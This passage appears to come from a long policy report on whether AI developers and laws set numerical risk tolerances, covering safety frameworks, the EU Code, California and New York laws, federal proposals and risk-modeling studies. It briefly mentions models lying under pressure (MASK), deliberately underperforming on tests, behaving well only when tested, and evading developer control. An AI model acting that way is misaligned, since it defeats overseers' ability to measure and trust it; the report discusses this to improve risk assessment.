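Even there, the score does not show how often the safeguards would fail in practice, because people can ask again. Suppose that making a weapon requires answers to ten restricted questions, and that each attempt to get an answer has an independent 1 in 20 chance of success. Someone who asks each question once has almost no chance of getting all ten answers:

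(1/20)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 trillion

Someone who tries each question up to 20 times has about a 1 percent chance, and someone who tries up to 60 times has about a 62 percent chance. The model's score on the test is 1 in 20 in all three cases.

The attempts are unlikely to be independent. A single trick might get past the safeguards for all ten questions, much as one power failure can disable several pumps. But the company might notice the repeated attempts and close the account, or the answers might be wrong.

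To get from the score to a probability of harm, an analyst would need to estimate how many people make serious attempts and how often they get the help they need. The analyst would also need to know how much this help improves their chances, compared with using books, search engines or another company's model, and how likely a successful attack is to cause a catastrophe. The model's contribution would then be

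attempts per year × chance of getting help × increase in chance of success × chance that a successful attack is catastrophic

For example, with ten attempts a year, a 1 in 5 chance of getting help, an increase of 1 percentage point in the chance of success, and a 1 in 10 chance that success means catastrophe, the result is

10 × 1/5 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 500 per year

These figures are invented, and the test score is relevant only to the second. If the number of attempts and the increase in the chance of success could each be ten times higher or lower, the result could range from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5 per year. Laboratory trials may narrow the estimate of how much a model helps, but they cannot measure how many people will try to build a weapon.

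The MASK score is even harder to convert, because nobody has established how lying in such a test relates to losing control of a model. An analyst would need to know whether models that lie under pressure are more likely to deceive their developers about something important, how often monitoring would miss the deception, and how much damage would follow. The blog post's author writes in a second copy of the post that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". xAI itself warned in December that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test. If so, its score might not predict how often it lies in ordinary use.

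### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher first scored three of the study's four parts, another scored the part on governance, and two others checked the results. A framework got 0 percent on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100 percent if its treatment was exemplary. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises.

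Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere, a Canadian developer, was last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51.

All twelve frameworks scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues found that developers often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. A framework could earn some credit without a number, because one criterion required only a qualitative tolerance, such as a scenario that the company would not accept.

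xAI's numbers did not give it an advantage over developers without any. In the part of the study that included risk tolerance, called risk analysis and evaluation, it scored 21 percent, the same as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI had the highest score in this part, 28 percent, and even a company that combined everyone's best practices would have scored no higher. On governance, the same combination would have scored 75 percent. Developers can therefore copy good governance from one another, but none of them offers a good model for setting a risk tolerance.

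The overall ranking depends on the weights. The researchers counted the four parts equally and weighted the criteria within each part by how important they thought each one was. If the risk analysis and evaluation part counted for half the total and the other three parts shared the rest equally, OpenAI would lead with about 32 percent, Anthropic would follow with 30, and Meta would overtake the Abu Dhabi company G42 for third place.

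The researchers also had a stake in the standard they applied. All six worked at SaferAI, an organisation that advocates quantified risk tolerances. They based their criteria on an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, one of the six, and colleagues. Under that proposal, developers would state the most risk they will accept as a probability and a severity. The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24 percent. The low scores therefore partly measure how far developers are from doing what SaferAI recommends. But the researchers explain all 780 scores, so a reader who rejects the standard can still check what each framework contains.

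The study assessed only the companies' frameworks, so a developer could score well while breaking its promises, or badly despite good private practices. The researchers point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a report on its test results, which it had promised to share. They add that a draft of xAI's framework had set specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and that xAI left the thresholds out of the final version, published the month after Grok 4's release.

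The Future of Life Institute compared developers' frameworks against the risk tolerance required by the EU's code of practice, and its findings were much the same as SaferAI's. Google DeepMind and Meta described their thresholds in words. Anthropic and OpenAI did too, except for some figures for automated AI research. Only xAI set numerical limits for weapons risks and loss of control. Three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, had no public framework.

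In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all received failing grades. The index covers six areas of safety, so xAI's fall does not show what the reviewers thought of its decision to remove the numbers.

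### The reasons developers give

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI explain why the risks are hard to estimate, but they do not directly explain why they set no numerical tolerance. In December 2025, xAI contrasted AI with aerospace engineering, where regulators use numerical targets. It argued that a general-purpose model has more possible uses than anyone can anticipate, and that outsiders are less able to report problems because most use is private. In its June 2026 framework, xAI added that the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios are "difficult to directly predict".

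Google DeepMind writes that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, so its assessments will often be partly subjective. OpenAI treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. It also says that nobody can fully study the risk from nuclear weapons without access to classified information. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft emphasises flexibility and expects major revisions as the science matures.

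Before it rewrote its policy, Anthropic admitted it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", according to the Future of Life Institute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, explains in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that developers created their frameworks because conventional risk management might not be adequate for the most extreme risks.

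Most of these are good reasons to distrust a risk estimate, but they do not prevent a company from stating a risk tolerance. Without a reliable forecast, the couple planning an outdoor wedding could still set their 10 percent threshold, but they would find it harder to tell whether the chance of rain exceeded it.

Google DeepMind's framework also suggests why a developer might not want a fixed ceiling on risk. The company wants its safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Anthropic also makes this trade-off.

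## What laws and codes require developers to say about acceptable risk

Governments began to influence AI safety frameworks in 2024. They have since asked developers to publish thresholds or criteria for catastrophic risk, but none of the four main laws and codes requires a developer to state the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept.

| Instrument | Standing in December 2026 | Severity of harm | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
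|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Voluntary | "Severe" risks, with no figure | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Voluntary way of complying with a binding law | No figure | The developer, in advance and with reasons |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | In force | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act (amended 2026) | In force from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | The developer |

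### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and others joined later. Each company promised to publish thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

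This comes close to requiring a risk tolerance, but the companies could define the thresholds by a model's capabilities instead of its estimated risk. A company could call it intolerable to release, without adequate safeguards, a model that helps novices make biological weapons, and never say how likely an attack would have to be for the risk to be intolerable. The companies were supposed to consult their home governments "as appropriate" and explain how they had chosen the thresholds. Nobody can enforce the commitments in court. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists them as a private-sector proposal that nobody has enacted.

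At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These would have given companies less freedom to set their own thresholds, although the countries also planned to define them partly by what a model could do. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without any shared thresholds.

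### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act describes these as large-scale effects on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights, but doesn't quantify them in deaths or money. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Of the four instruments, this code has the most detailed procedure for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, set out in its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

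The developer first estimates the probability and severity of each systemic risk, which it may express in numbers or in words such as "moderate" or "unlikely". It then defines measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable and why this method keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests have underestimated the model or people find ways around the safeguards. If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead.

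A developer could include a probability in its tiers, such as less than 1 in 100,000 per year, but does not have to. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, note that developers choose how much risk to accept but must do so in advance, which makes it harder for them to adjust their tolerance just before a release. Developers can still revise their frameworks as long as they explain the changes.

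The Code also leaves "acceptable" undefined, so a developer has to justify its tiers against its own standard. The European Commission, which enforces the Act, can challenge a weak justification but has no figure to compare with the developer's. Reactor companies also propose their own targets under the NRC's new rule, but the NRC has to approve them, and the Code has no equivalent approval.

### California and New York

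California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, is more exact about severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in property damage of more than $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

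- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

An incident that killed exactly 50 people and injured nobody else would fall just short of the threshold. Three separate incidents that killed 40 people each would not meet it either.

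The Act's only guide to likelihood is the phrase "foreseeable and material", with no percentage attached. An earlier version set the severity threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Lawmakers halved that number but kept the phrase.

California requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and follow it. They must describe how they set thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they review their safeguards before a release. The state does not set the thresholds or forbid developers to release a model that crosses one.

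The state can, however, seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own framework. This makes promises more credible, but it may discourage precise ones. A company that promised to keep the yearly risk below one in a million could be sued if its own documents showed a higher estimate. It would be much harder to sue a company that promised only to keep the risk "acceptable".

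New York's original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was stricter. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The law prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. This was a risk acceptance criterion stated in words rather than numbers, and a court could have used it to decide that a developer had accepted too much risk.

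The prohibition never took effect. Hochul had signed the law on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the new version closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states now define catastrophic risk the same way and require identical frameworks. The amendment lowered New York's casualty threshold from at least 100 to more than 50, so the law covers more incidents, but it also removed the state's only rule about how much risk a developer could take.

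### Two developers with different tolerances

Suppose two developers, Aspen and Birch, sell similar models. Aspen will release a model if it believes the chance of an incident that kills more than 50 people is at most 1 in 100 per year. Birch's limit is 1 in a million per year. At those limits, the chance of causing such an incident within ten years would be about 1 in 10 for Aspen and 1 in 100,000 for Birch.

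Two companies that accept different levels of risk could both sign the Seoul commitments by naming the same dangerous capabilities, and both could comply with the laws in California and New York. They could even publish identical frameworks, with the same capability thresholds and the same promise to keep risks at "acceptable levels". The difference would appear only in how much evidence each company required before releasing a model, and outsiders rarely see that decision.

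The wording of the laws could still affect Aspen and Birch differently. A 1 in 100 chance of killing more than 50 people is almost certainly a "material" risk, so Aspen would have to cover it in its assessments. Birch might argue that a one-in-a-million chance is not material, and therefore not legally a catastrophic risk. California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Aspen could not safely claim that its risk was one in a million. But if Aspen called the risk "low", a prosecutor would have trouble proving the statement false.

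Aspen would have the most difficulty in Europe, where it would have to justify its method and leave a safety margin. The Commission might find Aspen's reasons inadequate, especially if Aspen disclosed its figure. But the Code does not require Aspen to disclose a figure, and Aspen may never have calculated one.

Both developers would exceed the Dutch limit for a nuclear accident that kills 50 people (once in 2.5 million years), Birch by a factor of 2.5 and Aspen by a factor of 25,000. The laws also consider each developer separately. If five companies had the same risk as Aspen, and their incidents were independent, the chance of at least one in ten years would be

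1 − (0.99)⁵⁰ ≈ 40 percent

A developer can therefore comply with the laws and still pose a high level of risk. In November 2025, METR published a template for developers' frameworks, based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53. METR warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels" (METR, 2025).

### Bills in Congress and the draft Anthropic circulated

The United States has no federal law of this kind. The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced with members of both parties on 23 July 2026. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). No AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, according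 to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Senators were negotiating a bill of their own. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would give developers a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care can take likelihood into account without setting a maximum. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. Suppose that a safeguard would halve the chance of an incident causing $1 billion of damage. It would be worth

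$1 billion × 1/200 = $5 million per year

to a developer with Aspen's risk, but only $500 per year to one with Birch's. Under Hand's rule, a court would thus expect far more of Aspen. However, courts usually apply such rules after someone has suffered harm, and the judge would still have to estimate the probability.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its June 2026 plan for federal law, says that the government should be able to block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". The company then turned the plan into a draft bill, which Politico obtained and published in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only if it was found to "imminently risk" a catastrophe that killed or injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have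 to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model beyond human control.

The severity figures match California's, but "imminently" is a stricter test than "significant". Aspen's yearly risk of 1 in 100 is about 1 in 36,500 on any given day. A court might reasonably decide that this risk was not imminent, even though the model would have about a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe over ten years of use.

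TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that killing 49 people apparently "isn't really a problem". This confuses a severity figure with a risk tolerance, but the joke does point to a real weakness. If a court considered the risk imminent, the government could block a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 60 people, an average of 0.06 deaths, because 60 is above the severity figure. It could not block a model with a 1 in 2 chance of killing 40 people, an average of 20 deaths.

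The draft would also make any model hard to block. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, the AI safety campaigner, objected that the draft did not also tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The department could never set a standard for what counts as a "safe" model, so judges would have to decide in each case how much risk is acceptable.

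Anthropic had shown the draft to only a few congressional offices, and no member of Congress had introduced it. After the criticism, the company said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would override the frontier AI laws in California and New York.

### Amodei's outline

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) presents what Amodei calls an early outline of possible legislation. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The speed limits include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. This wait would limit how quickly the risk could grow, but it would not set a maximum level of risk.

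Amodei writes that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero but that good choices can make them "very small", without giving a number. He argues that developers and governments can change the odds of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed probability. This is a fair objection to treating a forecast as fixed. It also makes a risk tolerance more useful, because developers would know from a stated maximum how far they had to lower the odds.

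The outline is not yet a bill, and its prospects are uncertain. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes its reception outside Anthropic as chilly. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects legislation to become more likely when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, although the White House may resist it.

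### Hazard levels set by government

British legislators have raised the question of acceptable risk more directly. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the House of Commons on 18 November, lists ten gaps in AI regulation, the first headed "Define the harms and acceptable risks".

An American proposal from the same month, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would stop letting companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Instead, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level required. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them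 within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check the safeguards. Like Amodei's outline, the proposal would need legislation to bind anyone.

The proposal is modeled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. The department applies its categories to its own nuclear facilities, such as laboratories and weapons plants. They depend on how far serious harm could spread if the safeguards failed: beyond the site in Category 1, to other parts of the site in Category 2, and only close to the source in Category 3. Officials can often assign a category based on the weight of the radioactive material. Under the department's 1992 standard, 900 grams of plutonium-239 put a facility in Category 2, and 8.4 grams put it in Category 3.

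AI has no equivalent of grams of plutonium, so the agencies would probably have to rely on tests of what a model can do. Their hazard levels would resemble the capability thresholds developers already use. Anthropic, for example, based its AI Safety Levels loosely on biosafety levels. But Aspen and Birch would have to use the same safeguards for equally dangerous models, whatever risk each was willing to accept.

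A hazard category describes how bad an accident could be, not how likely it is once the safeguards are in place. To decide how strong the safeguards should be, the agencies would have to judge how much remaining risk to accept. They could make that judgment without calculating the risk, as the AEC did for early reactors.

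## Proposals to give AI a numerical risk target

Researchers have proposed several ways to hold AI developers to a numerical risk tolerance. Most proposals explain how to use such a number but leave governments or companies to choose it. Most of the figures in them are borrowed from other industries or invented as examples.

### How developers and regulators would use a target

Koessler and colleagues would use a risk tolerance mainly to set capability thresholds. A developer would first decide how much risk to accept, then work out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and estimate how the risk grows as models become more capable. The developer would set the threshold where the risk would exceed the tolerance. It could then test each model against the threshold without estimating the risk again each time. The NRC uses its safety goals in a similar way, to judge whether its rules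 are strict enough.

Thresholds set this way would take likelihood into account. Koessler and colleagues found that developers mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. Without a common measure, a company might unknowingly accept a 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths from cyberattacks but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same number from biological weapons.

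A company that must keep its risk below a set number has a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate different steps, so that no single assessor controls the total. Koessler and colleagues also think that AI risk estimates are too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. If an estimate exceeded the tolerance, the developer might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but would not automatically have to cancel the release.

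*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter system. A developer would translate its risk tolerance into pairs of measurements, one of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and one of protection, such as how often people get around the safeguards. The risk tolerance and the level of danger would together determine the minimum level of protection. A developer that could not reach that minimum would have to stop development until it could.

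In their invented example, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, needs a certain level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent per year. They acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably establish such links. A test can also quickly become useless. By July 2026, models were solving about 93 percent of Cybench, and Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, rejected it as a measure of risk because it was too easy.

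Both proposals would let developers set their own tolerances for now, but favor having regulators set them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) surveys the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries, then describes how that could work. Developers would have to model their risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with a preset tolerance before allowing a release.

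The survey also found that all five industries combine probabilities with guarantees against certain unacceptable events. AI developers would struggle to provide such guarantees because they do not design their models' inner workings piece by piece, as engineers design a reactor. They would therefore have to rely more on a numerical target than those industries do.

### Where the numbers would come from

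Regulators in other fields have chosen their numbers in three main ways, according to Koessler and colleagues. Some looked at risks that people already accept, such as driving, and a few weighed costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied another industry or country. Perhaps as a result, many, including the British nuclear regulators, use one in a million per year as an acceptable risk of death for an individual.

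That figure does not transfer well to AI. A reactor mainly endangers its neighbours, but an AI model could endanger people anywhere:

8 billion people × 1/1,000,000 per year = 8,000 deaths per year

A limit for individuals would therefore need a separate limit for large disasters, and regulators disagree widely about where to set one. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from one in a million per year under British rules on transporting dangerous substances to one in 100 billion per year under Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. The British rules treat anything above 1 in 10,000 per year as unacceptable. An AI regulator could adopt either country's figure and claim to be following established practice.

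The unit of a risk target matters too. Campos and colleagues convert the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours into one per 114,155 years of flying. A model has no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour. If people had a billion conversations with it every day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow one every day. A yearly limit avoids this problem, but an assessment that looked only 12 months ahead could miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

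A regulator would also have to decide how many kinds of harm each limit covers. The US once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, about the same total. If an AI regulator gave each new type of attack its own limit without lowering the others, the total permitted risk would keep growing.

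Campos and colleagues give one sample risk tolerance for AI, "No more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They meant to show how to word a tolerance and did not recommend that level. At 10 percent per year, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be about 65 percent.

Weighing costs and benefits might produce a number better suited to AI, but someone would have to put a value on the benefits. Shipping regulators have calculated how much benefit justifies one death by using airlines' revenue as a measure of aviation's value to society. An AI developer's revenue would be a poor guide to the value of a new drug or scientific discovery.

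### Broad bands instead of exact figures

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) use likelihood bands instead of exact probabilities. Assessors break each scenario into steps, as Rasmussen's team did, but place the final result in one of nine bands, which run from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion over a chosen period. They also choose one of six severity bands, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths.

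A table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9. If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the final result uses the highest well-supported estimate. The bands are meant to prevent false precision, and they make it easier to compare very different dangers.

They are also wide enough to hide large differences. Suppose a scenario has a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 and would kill between 40,000 and 3.5 million people. The expected number of deaths could be from 40 to 35,000, a factor of 875, but the method would assign the same risk level. The method also doesn't specify how much risk is tolerable. A regulator could add a limit by forbidding models above a certain risk level, but would still have to choose that level.

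### A worked example

Suppose a regulator decides that the chance of a model contributing decisively to a biological attack that kills 1,000 people must stay below 1 in 10,000 per year, the point at which the British transport rules call a risk unacceptable. An analyst who wanted to check a model against this target would need five inputs. The following values are all invented:

- Ten groups around the world are seriously trying to carry out such an attack.
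- Each group makes one attempt every two years.
- The model's safeguards fail in 1 attempt out of 100.
- When they fail, the model's help raises the attempt's chance of success by 1 in 1,000.
- A successful attack kills 1,000 people.

The model's contribution to the risk is then

10 × 1/2 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 20,000 per year

This is half the permitted level, so the model passes. It adds an average of 0.05 deaths per year.

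The number of groups and the added chance of success are both very uncertain. The table shows what happens if each is ten times lower or higher.

| Groups | Help adds 1 in 10,000 | Help adds 1 in 1,000 | Help adds 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 | **1 in 2,000** |
| 100 | 1 in 20,000 | **1 in 2,000** | **1 in 200** |

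The model misses the target in the three cases in bold and meets it in the other six. If all nine are equally likely, the median risk is 1 in 20,000, which meets the target, but the mean is about 1 in 1,500. The NRC uses the mean for its safety goals, and by that rule the model would fail.

The choice of target matters just as much. If the regulator had picked one in a million, the level British transport rules treat as acceptable, the model would have passed in only one of the nine cases. Under the Swiss figure of one in 100 billion, it would have failed in all nine.

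As Campos and colleagues suggest, a developer can also run the calculation backwards to find out how often its safeguards may fail. The limit is 1 attempt in 50 if there are ten groups and an added chance of 1 in 1,000, but only 1 in 5,000 if there are 100 groups and an added chance of 1 in 100. A company that did not know which case it was in could not tell whether its safeguards were good enough, but it would know that it needed to estimate the number of groups and the added chance.

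No single organisation has all the necessary information. Koessler and colleagues point out that developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on who might want to attack and where society is vulnerable.

### What experiments can measure

Experiments can help estimate the added chance of success. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

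This is better evidence than a written test because the participants had to do the physical work. It counts against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. But a trial of this size could easily miss a smaller effect. If it had two equal groups and 5 percent of the people without AI completed the tasks, AI would have to raise the completion rate to about 20 percent for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

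A much smaller effect could matter for the target. If AI raised the completion rate from 5 to 6 percent, and the rest of an attack would succeed one time in ten, the added chance of success would be

1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 1,000

which is the middle value in the table. Detecting that one-point increase with the same reliability would take about 16,000 participants.

The trial is relevant to only one of the five inputs. It also cannot establish what experts could do with AI, or what novices could do with the more capable models released since.

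Anterola and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND exercise in which access to a language model made no significant difference to the quality of attack plans. Anthropic has run trials in which participants wrote laboratory protocols with and without its models. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the factor of two that the company had chosen in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the company gave no error bands, so the differences between models may not be real.

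Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet set a defensible numerical threshold for biological risk. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no record from which to estimate how many would be attempted, how likely they would be to succeed or how many people they would kill. Experts can give estimates, but there are no outcomes to check them against.

### Published estimates for cyberattacks

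Cybercrime is common, so analysts have more data to work with. Anterola and colleagues calculate the yearly harm from each type of attack much as in the worked example, but in dollars, and subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

They applied this to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 out of 10 trials. They estimate that a model of that ability would add $67.9 billion a year to the damage if anyone could use it through a public service. They compare this with $1 billion, a figure taken from California's law. To get below that figure, the developer would have to cut the exposure from public access by about 98.5 percent. Keeping the model inside the company was the only option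 that clearly achieved this.

The figures are illustrative, as Anterola and colleagues say repeatedly. They chose the success rates, the number of extra attacks and the effect of restricting access themselves. The added harm would be about $13.6 billion if the true cost of cybercrime were at the bottom of its range, and about $136 billion if it were at the top. The comparison with California's law is also loose, because the law's $1 billion applies to a single incident while the estimate covers a whole year. Almost three-quarters of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, which cause many small losses rather than one catastrophe.

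The estimate also leaves out the help AI gives to defenders. If that help prevented three-quarters of the added harm from the common attacks, the total would still be $30.7 billion. The conclusion that unrestricted access would cause more than $1 billion in harm is therefore fairly robust within the model, though it depends on the invented inputs for more sophisticated attacks.

Although Anterola and colleagues estimate harm in dollars, they recommend a threshold based on a test result. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the simulated attack at all, and they write that this rule would stand even if the dollar figures changed. They did not estimate the harm from AI that automates AI research, for which they propose a trigger of AI progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months. Both triggers are precise, but neither sets an acceptable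 level of risk.

A group of related studies relies more on experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to ask them for a best guess and a confidence interval for every step of an attack, at several levels of AI ability. It uses a four-step procedure designed to reduce overconfidence. Monte Carlo simulation then combines the answers, as in the Reactor Safety Study.

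*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this to nine kinds of cyberattack. Because experts are scarce and expensive, the researchers also used language models to simulate them. They compared the two groups on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The human experts expected AI to increase the risk much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much. The researchers present their results as a starting point and warn against reading them as a forecast.

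A tenfold disagreement between expert groups can decide whether a model passes. In the worked example, one group might put the risk at 1 in 20,000 and approve the model, while the other might put it at 1 in 2,000 and reject it. The gap does not show which group is right. Replacing human experts with language models would make estimates cheaper, but would mean using AI to judge how dangerous AI is.

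### What nobody has solved yet

Two papers list the remaining problems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of managing risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Staff of SaferAI, which advocates numerical tolerances, contributed to both papers, so the criticisms come partly from supporters of the idea.

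A numerical risk target is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because nobody can list all the ways it might cause harm. Reactor analysts also missed accidents, but they were studying a machine with a fixed purpose and a known set of parts. An AI model has no such limits, so analysts must choose a few scenarios and add up the risk from those. Participants in the workshop thought that many current methods therefore give a lower bound on the total risk. To confirm that a model's risk is below a maximum, a regulator needs an upper bound.

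Attackers also change their behaviour, but Jackson and colleagues note that most risk models describe one typical attack against one fixed defence. In the worked example, the safeguards fail in 1 of 100 attempts. Suppose someone publishes a trick that defeats them every time, and the developer takes a week to fix it. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, the average failure rate rises to about 3 in 100 and the yearly risk to about 1 in 7,000, which misses the target. If every group waits for such a week to attack, the yearly risk is 1 in 200.

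Tests are less informative if a model can recognise them. A model that deliberately does badly in a test will look less dangerous than it is, and one that behaves well only when tested will make its safeguards look better than they are. Anterola and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for Opus 4.6's lower result in Anthropic's trials. Repeating the test with more participants would reduce the effect of chance but not correct this error.

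Most models also treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. A model with five inputs has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Suppose that only one of the ten groups in the worked example is skilled. It gets past the safeguards 1 time in 10, and the model's help then adds 1 in 100 to its chance of success. The other nine never get past the safeguards and would gain nothing from the help. The averages across all ten groups are still 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, but the risk is

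1/2 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 2,000 per year

The true risk is ten times the original answer, so the model misses the target even though every average in the calculation was correct.

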